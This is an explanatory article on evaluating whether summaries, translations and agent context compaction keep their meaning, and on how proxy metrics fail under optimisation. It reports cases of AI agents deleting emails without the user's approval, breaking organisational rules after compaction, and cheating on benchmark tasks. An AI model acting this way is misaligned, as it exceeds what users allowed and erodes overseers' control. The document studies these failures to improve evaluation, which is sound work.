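# Measuring whether transformed text keeps its meaning: proxy measures and how they fail when optimised

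## What a transformed text is meant to keep, and why this is measured indirectly

A text transformation is any process that turns one text, the *source*, into another that should keep some or all of its meaning. Common kinds are translation, summary, simplification, paraphrase and compression. Lawyers rely on translations of contracts, and patients rely on plain-language versions of scan reports. Language models now summarise their own long conversations so they can continue a task. In each case, someone needs to know whether the *transformed text* still means what the source meant. *Drift* is any change in meaning between the two, whether by omission, addition or alteration. Evaluators seldom look for drift directly. They measure something easier to obtain, such as a similarity score or a language model's rating, and treat a good result as a sign that the meaning survived.

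How much a text may change depends on the transformation. A paraphrase should change only the wording. *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) says that a good paraphrase must keep the meaning of its input and also differ from it in wording, and that translation lacks this second requirement. A summary may leave things out. A simplification may replace a specialist term with words that lay readers understand, and it often has to add an explanation that the source did not need. Compression ranges from trimming a sentence to *compaction*, in which software replaces the long working record of an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps) with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue.

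### A rule for an email assistant

Take a rule that someone has written for an email assistant, and a shortened version of it.

> Source: "The assistant may delete messages more than 30 days old, except those from clients, once the user has confirmed."
>
> Transformed: "The assistant deletes messages more than 30 days old."

The second sentence is fluent, on topic and half the length, but it loses three parts of the source's meaning. It turns a permission into a description of what the assistant does, and it omits the exception for clients and the condition that the user must confirm first.

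Something similar happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for approval. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison republished. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds.

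Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. Their agent reviewed an inbox under the instruction not to act until the user said so, went through compaction, and then received a neutral prompt such as "continue". In 100 sessions, it deleted no emails before compaction, but in 30 it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The summary had omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. In the other 47, the agent deleted nothing, so judging the summaries by whether it deleted emails would have missed those omissions. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with violations to 13, which suggests that losing the instruction explains much of the problem, but not all of it.

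### What can go missing

The email rule, with one edit at a time, gives a fairly complete list of the ways in which meaning can change.

| What changes | An edit to the rule |
|---|---|
| Fact | "delete" becomes "archive" |
| Number | "30 days" becomes "90 days" |
| Who does what | the user deletes, once the assistant has confirmed |
| Negation | "may delete" becomes "may not delete" |
| Permission or certainty | "may delete" becomes "deletes" |
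| Frequency | "may delete" becomes "may occasionally delete" |
| Scope | "messages" becomes "messages and files" |
| Condition | "once the user has confirmed" disappears |
| Exception | "except those from clients" disappears |
| Tone | "The assistant gets to bin your old mail, clients' aside, once you give the nod" |

Several of these edits leave nearly every word in place. One manipulation in *ALEE* (2026), a test of numerical representations of text, swaps who does what to whom but keeps most of the vocabulary. *MedFabric* (2026) collects single-word edits to clinical claims: a different imaging threshold, "lower" for "higher", one signalling protein for another, "with" for "without". The altered sentences read as smoothly as the originals, so nobody can catch the change without the source. The flipped negation was the hardest to detect.

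Certainty needs separate treatment because *may* can express either permission, as in the email rule, or doubt, as in a medical report. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models, most of them small, rewrite single sentences from research findings and chest X-ray reports. One model changed a remark that lung disease might explain what the radiologist saw into a statement that it did. Plain paraphrasing gives a model little reason to alter anything, yet when the models paraphrased research findings, they changed the expressed certainty in 37.5% to 64% of outputs, depending on the model. When they rewrote findings for a newspaper, they changed it in up to 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times likelier to raise certainty than to lower it. These figures are themselves based on an indirect measure, because another language model compared the sentences, but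 Belem and colleagues checked that measure against the judgments of 129 people.

The scope of a claim tends to change in the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with their sources. They looked for results about a particular sample that had become statements about people in general, past tense that had become present, and descriptions that had become recommendations. For medical articles, the odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries. Explicitly asking the models for accuracy made broad claims more common. The ten models date from early 2025 or before, and the Claude models among them stayed close to the originals, so the rate is a poor guide to current systems, though this kind of error is still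 worth checking for.

People also overstate claims, and others repeat the overstatement. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) cites a sample of health news in which 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had overstated it, against 18% when the release had not. Kaliutau wants editors to protect a text's *commitments*, meaning what a statement binds its author to, including its certainty, frequency, scope, conditions and exceptions. A passage can lose several of these and still keep its overall message.

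Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, distinguish two kinds of overstatement. A rewrite can increase a claim's scope, which is the set of situations it covers, or its strength, which is how firmly it is asserted for each situation. For example, "The method may improve performance in this basin" gains scope if "this basin" becomes "all basins", and gains strength if "may improve" becomes "substantially and consistently improves". Chen and colleagues count a deleted condition as a gain in strength. In the email rule, it looks at least as much like a gain in scope, because without the condition the rule also covers deletions that no user has confirmed.

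Whether a change in tone counts as a loss depends on the criterion. Chen and colleagues observe that a shift to a more formal register changes the text if the criterion is tone, but not if it is how well a claim fits its evidence. We therefore can't tell which losses matter from a list of possible losses alone.

### Entailment in both directions, and why it is too strict

Logic offers a definition that looks as if it might settle the matter. One text *entails* another if the first cannot be true unless the second is. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, also give a softer version for everyday language: a person who reads and trusts the first text would infer that the second is most likely true. For the strict version, write S for the source, T for the transformed text and B for the background knowledge that all readers share.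 The two texts have the same meaning if both of these hold:

- S and B together entail T;
- T and B together entail S.

"Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "The Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" only if the background knowledge B includes the fact that whatever a person paints is that person's work. That knowledge doesn't support the reverse entailment, because a person's work may be something they composed or sculpted.

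If S does not entail T, the transformation has added or strengthened something, and if T does not entail S, it has dropped or weakened something. Kaliutau proposes testing the first direction without any logic, by looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. For the email rule, one such situation is that the user goes on holiday, never confirms anything, and every old message stays where it is. This fits the source but contradicts the short version. The test also works in reverse. If a client's message from two months ago disappears overnight without the user being asked, that fits the short version but breaks the source rule, so the email example fails in both directions.

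Ordinary usage is looser than this, even for paraphrase. In a corpus described in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found entailment in both directions in only 64% of the pairs they had marked as paraphrases, in one direction in 28%, and in neither in 8%. In one such pair, one text referred to actually getting something and the other only to having a higher chance of getting it. *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) gives "Yoga is used to calm down body and mind" and "Yoga helps you relax, physically and mentally" as an example of sentences with exactly the same meaning. The two are close, but people could use yoga to calm down without it helping them relax.

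The definition fails altogether for summaries, since a summary that leaves anything out cannot entail the whole source. The natural fallback is to require only the first direction, so that everything in the summary must follow from the source. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis describe most work on sentence compression in this way. In their example, a human editor cut "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend the hearing on Friday, he said" to "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend." The shorter sentence omits the hearing and the day, which does not stop it following from the original. But it only nearly follows, because the editor also cut "he said", which showed that the claim was someone else's.

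Leaving out a detail usually weakens a text's claims, so they stay true if the source was true. But leaving out a restriction, such as "except those from clients" or "once the user has confirmed", makes the claims stronger. A summariser who trims restrictions as if they were details therefore produces a false statement without adding anything.

One-way entailment also has the opposite defect of accepting summaries that are true but useless. "The assistant may delete some old messages once the user has confirmed" follows from the email rule. This summary is enough for a customer who wants to know roughly what the product offers, but a programmer who had to build the product from it would not know how old a message must be or that clients are exempt.

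The practical alternative is to write down, before looking at any output, what must survive for a stated use. If an agent is going to act on the email rule, the list might run:

1. deletion is something the assistant is allowed to do, and nothing obliges it to;
2. the age limit is 30 days;
3. messages from clients are exempt;
4. the user confirms first.

For the customer's overview, the first and fourth items would probably be enough. Such lists are already in use. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) includes a compression prompt that tells the model to keep entities with their attributes, exact quantities, conditions and exceptions, and comparisons. Wang and colleagues stored the user's constraints on a separate list, which their system attached to the summary after compaction. More than 90% of the constraints then survived, compared with an average of 17%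 for the ordinary compactors they tested. The weakness of such lists is that nobody will check anything left off them.

### Targets and proxies

A list of this kind states the *target*, which is that these parts of the source's meaning survive. A careful reader with both texts and the list could check this directly, and should do so for a single contract or drug leaflet. But direct checking is impractical for large numbers of texts. Peters and Chin-Yee fixed their total at 4,900 summaries to keep the labelling manageable. Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people to compare 240 pairs of sentences and still concluded that human annotation in the quantity they needed "is not scalable", partly because people disagree about such comparisons. Nobody reads everything an AI agent compacts during a long task against the original. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly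 Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on long programming and research tasks, and at the lowest setting the GPT models compacted their records 15 to 28 times on average in a single run.

So evaluators use a *proxy*, a quantity they measure in place of the target because it is cheaper or easier to obtain. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that every metric is a proxy. Platforms count clicks to learn what people like, and school authorities use test scores to learn who teaches well. Thomas and Uminsky also describe a model that was meant to predict strokes but had largely learned to pick out patients who use health care a lot. This happened because the data recorded diagnoses, which patients get only if they see a doctor.

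A proxy can miss the target even when no one is trying to game it. In experiments by Salle and colleagues, forcing compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with the longest memory. Yet on one of the benchmarks, the first summary had already dropped about a third of the rules against cheating, a loss that was not visible in the scores.

A proxy becomes less reliable when people try to raise its score. Suppose a crude proxy checks a summary of the email rule for "assistant", "delete", "messages" and "30 days". Someone who measures a thousand ordinary summaries with it learns a little about the summariser, since summaries that lack those words have probably lost the rule. Someone who generates fifty summaries of each source and keeps the highest scorer, or trains the summariser on the score, is optimising. How hard the process selects or trains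 for the score is the *optimisation pressure*. Under pressure, a summariser drifts towards whatever the proxy rewards. The short version of the rule gets full marks despite its three losses, so the summariser has no incentive to keep the exception or the condition.

The usual name for this is *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks looked for the measure of the money supply most steadily related to national income, and hence to inflation, and adopted it as a target. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). He later called this "a humorous, throwaway line" in an encyclopedia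 entry, which a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The best-known version comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper drew on a chapter by Keith Hoskin, and in his entry Goodhart treats her sentence as a restatement of the same idea. But it drifts from the original by dropping "will tend to" and extending a remark about statistical regularities to every measure. Goodhart's weaker claim is safer to rely on, because how badly a proxy fails depends on the proxy and on the pressure put on it.

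Five families of proxy are commonly used for transformed text. Task-based measures score how well a person or program does a task that depends on the transformed text. Question-based measures compare answers based on the source with answers to the same questions based on the transformed text. Similarity and entailment scores compare the texts themselves, using shared words, numerical representations of meaning, or a model's estimate of whether one text follows from the other. Rubric scores come from a *model judge*, a language model prompted to score or approve a text, using a written list of criteria called the *rubric*. Reconstruction measures count how much of the source a model can rebuild from the transformed text alone.

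## Judging a transformation by performance on a later task

People usually want a transformed text for some purpose, so it seems natural to judge the text by how well it serves that purpose. For example, a patient reads a plain-language scan report to decide whether to ring the doctor, and an agent reads a summary of its own record to finish a job. The evaluator gives the source to some readers (or one copy of a model) and the transformed text to others, sets them all the same task, and compares the scores. If the scores match, the evaluator concludes that the transformation kept the meaning.

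In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote students' forum posts to make the writers harder to identify. They report that the rewriting preserves "downstream task performance", where the tasks were to predict a post's subject, how confused the student was, and what level of thinking the question involved. This result matters to anyone who wants to train such a predictor on the rewritten posts, but it doesn't show that each post still asks the same question. For example, changing "Why does ice float?" to "Why does ice sink?" would alter the question but leave its subject as physics.

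If a solver scores the same on the original and transformed texts, this suggests that it could do this task without whatever the transformation changed. To conclude that the meaning survived, an evaluator also has to assume four things, any of which can be false even when the scores are equal: that the task draws on all the meaning that matters, that the solver gets this meaning only from the text, that the transformation has not made the task easier, and that the equal average scores come from the same answers.

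### Tasks that need only part of the text

Suppose one assistant works from the shortened email rule, "The assistant deletes messages more than 30 days old", and another works from the full rule. If an evaluator tests both on an inbox that contains no client messages, with a user who always confirms, neither makes a mistake. Their scores could differ if the inbox contained a client message or the user sometimes said no.

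In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests of *prompt compression* (shortening the text a language model receives, to save computing) often require knowing only the text's general topic or main names. They gave a small model, Mistral-7B, either full texts or texts compressed by one of two methods. LLMLingua deletes words that carry little information, while xRAG turns a whole text into a single vector, which the model receives in place of a word.

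Compressing scientific papers before the model summarised them lowered the summaries' similarity score by only about 4%, even though many of their claims no longer had a basis in the paper. A second model split the summaries into separate claims and checked each one for support in the paper. Average support was 0.97 for summaries of the full papers, 0.62 after compression with LLMLingua and 0.39 with xRAG.

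Task performance can constrain a prompt's wording even less. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studied prompts that consist of numerical vectors instead of words. Training adjusts the vectors until a model does a task well, and researchers can try to read the result by replacing each vector with the word whose own vector is nearest. Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts for five classification tasks, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, while pulling them towards 62 unrelated texts. Some of these texts were instructions for a different task and others were random sentences. On most tasks the nearest words matched the unrelated text almost exactly, and accuracy fell by about 2% or less. A prompt can therefore perform well even when the words nearest its vectors are unrelated to its task. The experiment doesn't show that an irrelevant sentence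 can replace an instruction, because the model received the vectors rather than the words.

Sometimes a researcher needs only the narrow conclusion, for example when asking whether a model that reasons in writing depends on the exact phrasing of its reasoning or only on the meaning. In a 2025 experiment, another model paraphrased 10,000 correct mathematical solutions by an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a base model then learned to imitate the paraphrases. It became about as accurate as the same base model trained on the originals, which suggests that the original phrasing contributed little on those problems. The strength of this evidence depends on the paraphraser. If it left most of the phrasing alone, the scores would have matched whether or not phrasing mattered. If it dropped or garbled steps, matching scores would mean only that the model could do without them.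 The scores alone can't show which happened, so someone has to compare the paraphrases with the originals.

### What the solver already knew

A reader who knows who painted the Mona Lisa will answer correctly from a good summary, a bad one or a blank page. The remedy is a *no-text baseline*, in which the same solver attempts the same questions with no text at all. The evaluator can then work out how much of the text's contribution survived:

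retained share = (score with transformed text − score with no text) ÷ (score with source − score with no text)

Suppose a solver's accuracy is 92% with the source, 85% with the transformed text and 55% with no text. The source added 37 points and the transformed text added 30, so the transformed text retained 30/37, or 81%, of the gain. Dividing 85 by 92 gives 92%, which understates the loss because it includes the 55% the solver would have scored anyway. Even the 81% does not measure how much meaning was kept, since the seven lost points could include every question about an exception.

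Łajewska and colleagues measured such a baseline for most of their tasks. The table uses their accuracy figures for LLMLingua, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Task | Source | Compressed | No text | Compressed ÷ source | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 77.3% | 72.7% | 59.0% | 94% | 75% |
| Questions that combine several documents | 66.4% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 46% | 8% |
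| The same questions, with only the relevant paragraphs | 77.2% | 69.6% | 27.6% | 90% | 85% |
| School mathematics, with worked examples as the text | 47.7% | 30.5% | 44.0% | 64% | below zero |

In the second row, the compressed documents were hardly better than no documents, although nearly half the value of the originals seems to have survived if judged by the simple ratio. In the mathematics row, the original worked examples helped the model slightly, but with the compressed ones it did worse than with none. When the source adds only a few points, as it does there, a small change in any score changes the retained share a lot, so it is better to report all three scores.

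Guessing can inflate scores, as prior knowledge does. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model would still obey a user's constraint after compaction by having it choose between two responses, only one of which complied. In their tool-use sessions, the model chose the compliant response 54.4% of the time on average. Random guessing would score 50%, and only 11.6% of the constraints were still in the summaries. When Wang and colleagues placed the constraint directly after the summary, compliance rose to 98.4%. They use that figure as the ceiling in a formula they call effective retention, which otherwise works like the one above. This ceiling separates the loss of the constraint from any other harm that compaction does to the model's performance.

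A model may also follow a rule that its summary dropped, because it learned the rule in training. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, let them work until compaction, and then made a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in view, but after a single compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. The increase was 50 percentage points for five rules specific to an organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 spending limit. It was only 6 points for four rules that models tend to follow anyway, and no model disclosed a customer's social security number. An evaluator who tested only rules of the second kind would see almost no harm in a summariser that deleted every rule.

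Chen also ran the no-text baseline, in which models that never received the rule broke it in 47% of runs. Compaction therefore left the rule with roughly a third of its effect (17 of 47 percentage points). One model, DeepSeek-V4, broke the rule more often after compaction (16 of 27 runs) than when it never received the rule (10 runs), but the difference is uncertain with so few runs.

The baseline depends on the solver. A newer model may already know more of the answers, and a specialist can fill gaps in a text that a patient couldn't. Evaluators therefore have to measure the baseline again whenever they change the solver. With human readers, they also need a separate group for each condition, since people can't forget a text they have just read.

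### Losses that the solver can repair

An agent can often make up for a poor summary by looking things up again. Salle and colleagues think this helps explain why task scores barely moved in many of their runs. Their agents reproduced machine-learning papers, rebuilt command-line programs from scratch and trained small language models. Each agent's work stayed in files that it could reread after each compaction. But the rules against cheating in the program-rebuilding tasks appeared only in the opening instructions.

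The first summary lacked about one of these three rules, and the average loss grew to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so a dropped rule is unlikely to return. Losses varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per summary on average and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73. A language model counted the missing rules. When one of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels, most disagreements concerned rules that the model had wrongly marked as present, so the true losses are probably a little larger.

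Salle and colleagues then extracted 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real coding sessions, in which people had steered the agent as it worked. The next summary lost 6.2% of the requirements for features, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as a file that the agent must not touch. Tests of the finished program would mostly check the features, so the program could pass every test even when the summary had lost the instructions and exclusions. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with different summarisers, which kept constraints on how to reach an answer least often.

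These figures measure what the summaries lost, but Salle and colleagues did not measure how the losses affected the 44 sessions. Missing rules also do not explain why agents cheated in the benchmark runs, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues is more informative because its outcome depended directly on the instruction at risk. Unapproved deletions occurred in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before. Even a well-chosen outcome misses many losses, though. In a subset of Chen's runs, three model judges voted on whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not. In the other 60%, the agent happened to follow the rule without it.

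In *CompAct-Bench* and *KEEP-BENCH*, ordinary task scores did expose loss. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three. The researchers stopped each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the same point, with only as many actions as the original successful run had needed from there. Success fell from 100% to 56.7% on average, and to 68.5% with the best summariser. These figures overstate the damage somewhat, because an agent that usually but not always solves a task can pass three trials by luck, but such luck is unlikely to account for most of so large a drop.

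The action limit matters because it stops the agent from redoing lost work. Where the information is stored matters at least as much. In web research, the agent's findings existed only in its history, and success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming, where finished work stays in the code, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points.

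*CompAct-Bench* includes a programming baseline in which agents continue from partly finished code with no history or summary. At the quarter mark, these agents succeeded in 66.7% of tasks, slightly more than the 64.0% for agents given a summary, so a good programming score at that stage is no evidence that the summary kept anything. At the three-quarter mark, the summary did help, raising success from 71.9% to 86.1%.

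*KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) left the reader model no source of information other than the text. It replaced the people, places and other entities in its questions with invented ones, so that the model could not already know the answers. Each question in the pilot study also had two valid answers, because a name in it could refer to either of two things, and a response had to give both to count as correct. The researchers first checked the compressed texts directly for every fact the reasoning required. They then gave the reader model the original text, a compression that had kept all those facts, or a compression that had lost at least one of them.

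| Text given to the reader | Both answers correct, out of 200 questions |
|---|---|
| Original | 188 (94.0%) |
| Compression with every required fact | 192 (96.0%) |
| Compression with a fact missing | 23 (11.5%) |

The requirement for two answers explains only part of the gap. The reader found one answer in 40.0% of cases and the other in 27.0% when given the defective compressions, compared with more than 95% for each when given the original. The invented names evidently mattered too. The result covers only questions for which at least one of seventeen compressors produced a complete compression, so it doesn't measure how often compressors succeed. On the full benchmark, the best compressor kept every required fact in 66.8% of cases, even though the source texts averaged just 3,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

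A task score reveals lost information when the solver needs that information to succeed and can get it only from the text. The pilot was designed to meet both requirements. They are met less well by another set of *KEEP-BENCH* questions, in which one step of the reasoning is true only under a stated condition. If a compression dropped the condition but kept the single answer, a reader could still answer correctly, so Man and colleagues check the compressed text for the condition. Another option is to write questions that cover the source point by point, which makes the task a different kind of measure.

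### When the transformation supplies the answer

A transformation can also raise the score by stating a conclusion that the solver would otherwise have to work out. Suppose a test question is "A client's message is 45 days old and the user has confirmed. May the assistant delete it?" Someone reading the original rule has to work out that the exception still applies after confirmation. If a simplified version adds "Client messages stay, even if the user confirms", more readers will answer correctly. The score rises whether the addition is a welcome clarification or settles something that the rule's author had left open.

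The problem is worse when the program that shortens the text is also given the question. Compressors in *KEEP-BENCH* receive it along with the source, as they would in a system that retrieves documents to answer a query. In a test without invented facts, such a compressor might write the correct answer into the compressed text whether or not the source contained it. The ordinary no-text baseline would not catch this, because it only measures how well the reader answers without any text. A second baseline, in which the compressor receives the question without the source and the reader answers from the compressor's output, would catch it.

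*CompAct-Bench* offers indirect evidence that summaries add conclusions. Annotators compared the summaries from failed runs with the original histories and found that an unresolved guess had become an established fact in 56.7% of the runs that ended early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. In these runs the error may have misled the agent. But the annotators looked only at failures. When a guess happens to be right, the same error saves the agent from having to check it, and the run counts as a success. A task score can therefore reward a summariser for presenting guesses as facts when the guesses are right.

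A retained share above 100% is a reason to look for additions, though it does not prove there are any. In the *KEEP-BENCH* pilot, readers did slightly better with complete compressions than with the original texts, by four questions out of 200. This could be chance, or the shorter texts may have contained fewer distractions. Checking whether each statement in the transformed text follows from the source would show whether anything was added.

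### Losses and gains that cancel out

An average score can stay the same while individual answers change. For example, a model could score 80% on the same 1,000 questions whether it reads the source or the transformed text, but get different questions wrong each time.

| | Right with transformed text | Wrong with transformed text |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with source** | 740 | 60 |
| **Wrong with source** | 60 | 140 |

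Sixty answers went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, so 12% of the answers changed while accuracy stayed the same. If the 60 losses all concern exceptions, and the 60 gains come from simpler wording elsewhere, the transformation has removed the exceptions from the text and the average does not show this.

Even as a statement about the average, "no significant difference" means only that the data would not be surprising if the true difference were zero. The true difference may be zero, or the test may have been too small to detect it. A confidence interval shows which differences remain plausible. Here the standard error of the difference is √120 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs about 2.1 points either side of zero. With 100 questions and six changes in each direction, the interval would run about 6.8 points either side. That result would not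 be significant either, but a loss of six points would remain plausible. A non-significant result should therefore not count as proof that nothing was lost, because using fewer questions makes a real loss harder to detect.

To claim equivalence, an evaluator should decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then show that the whole interval falls within that margin. The 1,000 questions are enough to support the claim with a margin of three points, but with a margin of one point the evaluator would need about 4,600, if answers kept changing at the same rate. The usual equivalence test, at the 5% level, uses the slightly narrower 90% interval, which here is about 1.8 points either side. When the task was training small models, Salle and colleagues found intervals so wide that they declined to conclude anything about when compaction should happen.

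Passing an equivalence test still leaves the 60 lost answers unexplained, so it makes sense to report the changed items as well. This is already done in research on model compression, which shrinks the model rather than the text. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls a changed answer a *flip*. In most cases, compression changed a model's accuracy by no more than 2%, but it could flip 5% or more of the answers, and up to 13.6%. Models with many flips were also significantly worse in extended conversation, which their accuracy had not indicated. Xu and colleagues had already defined a similar measure, "label loyalty", in 2021, according to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026).

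Some flips are noise, since a model may answer differently the second time even if nothing has changed, and human readers certainly do. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision-making model can be compressed, measures this noise by rerunning the uncompressed model under slightly different computing conditions and counting the flips. The same control works for texts. If 70 of the 1,000 answers change between two runs on the source, the transformation may account for only about 50 of the 120 changes.

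Gains do not always offset losses. In *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut 250 school mathematics problems to about half their length and gave both versions to a model called LLaDA. It solved 61 problems in both versions, 69 only in the original and 3 only in the compressed one, so accuracy fell from 52% to 26%. On another 89 problems, it gave two different wrong answers. Neither accuracy nor a table of right and wrong answers like the one above shows these changes, so an evaluator has to compare the answers themselves to find them.

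## Asking the same questions of both texts

A task reveals a loss only if it happens to need the missing part. An evaluator can get round this by building the task from the source, so that each statement in it becomes a question. The work has four steps:

1. List the separate statements that the source makes.
2. Write at least one question about each statement.
3. Answer every question twice, once from the source alone and once from the transformed text alone, allowing "doesn't say" as an answer.
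4. Compare the two answers.

People can do all of this by hand. In automated versions, language models usually do the first three steps, and a formula or another model compares the answers.

For the email rule and its short version, "The assistant deletes messages more than 30 days old", five questions might be:

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the short version |
|---|---|---|
| Who deletes the messages? | The assistant | The assistant |
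| How old must a message be? | More than 30 days | More than 30 days |
| Must the assistant delete old messages, or may it choose not to? | It may choose not to | Doesn't say |
| Whose messages are exempt? | Clients' | Doesn't say |
| What has to happen first? | The user confirms | Doesn't say |

The last three questions show that the short version lost the permission, the exception and the condition. An evaluator who asked only the first two would give it full marks.

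### Which text the questions come from

Questions written from the source reveal omissions, but they reveal an addition only if it changes the answer to one of them. If the short version added that the assistant empties the spam folder every night, none of the five questions would reveal it. To find additions, the evaluator writes questions from the transformed text ("What does the assistant do every night?") and checks whether the source supports the answers.

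Research on summaries has often worked in this second direction, according to *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023). A program picks out names and important nouns in the summary, generates questions about them, and looks for the answers in the original document. This catches invented content, but a summary that leaves out almost everything can still get a perfect score. Questions based on the source count every legitimate omission as a failure, unless the evaluator limits them to content the summary must keep.

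Comparing the answers can also hide a loss. Suppose the question is "Which messages does the assistant delete?" The answer from the short version is "messages more than 30 days old", and the answer from the source is "messages more than 30 days old except those from clients". A common formula, word-level F1, calculates the share of each answer's words that also appear in the other answer, then takes the harmonic mean of the two shares. Here the shares are 6/6 and 6/10, so the score is 0.75 out of 1, even though the first answer omits the exception for clients.

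### Why a translation score is not enough

Translation researchers already have metrics that score a sentence automatically, so writing questions is worthwhile only if those metrics miss something. Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues tested nine of them in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022). They translated sentences into English and gave the results to programs trained on English to do one of three tasks: turn questions about flights into database queries, find answers in a paragraph, or keep track of what a customer wanted in a conversation. They kept only the examples that the programs had handled correctly in the original English, so that a failure would point to the translation.

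The metrics barely distinguished the translations that caused failures from those that didn't. They scored between 0.01 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. One translation of a Chinese flight request dropped the words "United Airlines", yet its metric score was 0.51, far above the cut-off of about −0.03 for an acceptable translation. The true relationship may be a little stronger than these figures suggest, because a manual check found that 5% to 25% of the errors examined, depending on the job, were the fault of the programs and not the translations. One program could handle "nonstop" flights but not "direct" ones. These results are for single sentences, and the same kind of metric can still help to show which of two translation systems is better when its scores are averaged over a large test set.

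In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) found a similar gap. They had models translate 360 short English passages, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation, which amounts to asking a single question whose answer should always be one. EuroLLM 22B had the highest average quality score in all three languages, but readers counted correctly in only 77% to 81% of its translations. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly lower on quality, but readers counted correctly in 87% to 89% of its translations. Readers usually miscounted because a pronoun or noun changed gender partway through, making one person look like two.

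In a second experiment, Mohammed and colleagues had AI agents play a version of the strategy game Diplomacy, with some of their messages passing through a translator. In 46 cases the translator turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Over 75 games, the number of these reversals barely correlated with the quality score (0.08), but correlated somewhat with failed orders (0.32) and clashes between units (0.34). The quality score mainly reflected surface faults, such as a translator adding "here is the translation" to a message.

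### AskQE

*ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) automated the question method for people who must decide whether to pass on a translation they can't read. GPT-4o lists the facts in an English sentence, and a classifier discards any that contradict the sentence, which leaves about three. Llama-3 70B writes questions from the sentence and these facts, then answers them from the sentence. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and Llama answers the same questions from the result. The score is the average similarity between the two answers to each question. Translating back into English can introduce or hide errors, as it can when back-translation is itself the measure.

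To test AskQE, Ki and colleagues had GPT-4o insert eight kinds of error into translations of COVID-19 material into five languages. The average word-level F1 was 0.82 for misspellings and 0.50 for errors that changed the meaning of a word or phrase. AskQE did poorly on changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". Ki and colleagues class these as minor, but the difference between a "rare" and a "very rare" side effect could matter to a patient.

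The scores were much closer together on real biomedical translations that professional translators had marked for errors. Average F1 was 0.74 for translations whose worst error was neutral and 0.69 for those whose worst error was critical. The answer that lost the client exception scored 0.75, so it would not stand out in either group. The best version of AskQE had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the professionals' judgments, the highest of the measures compared but still low.

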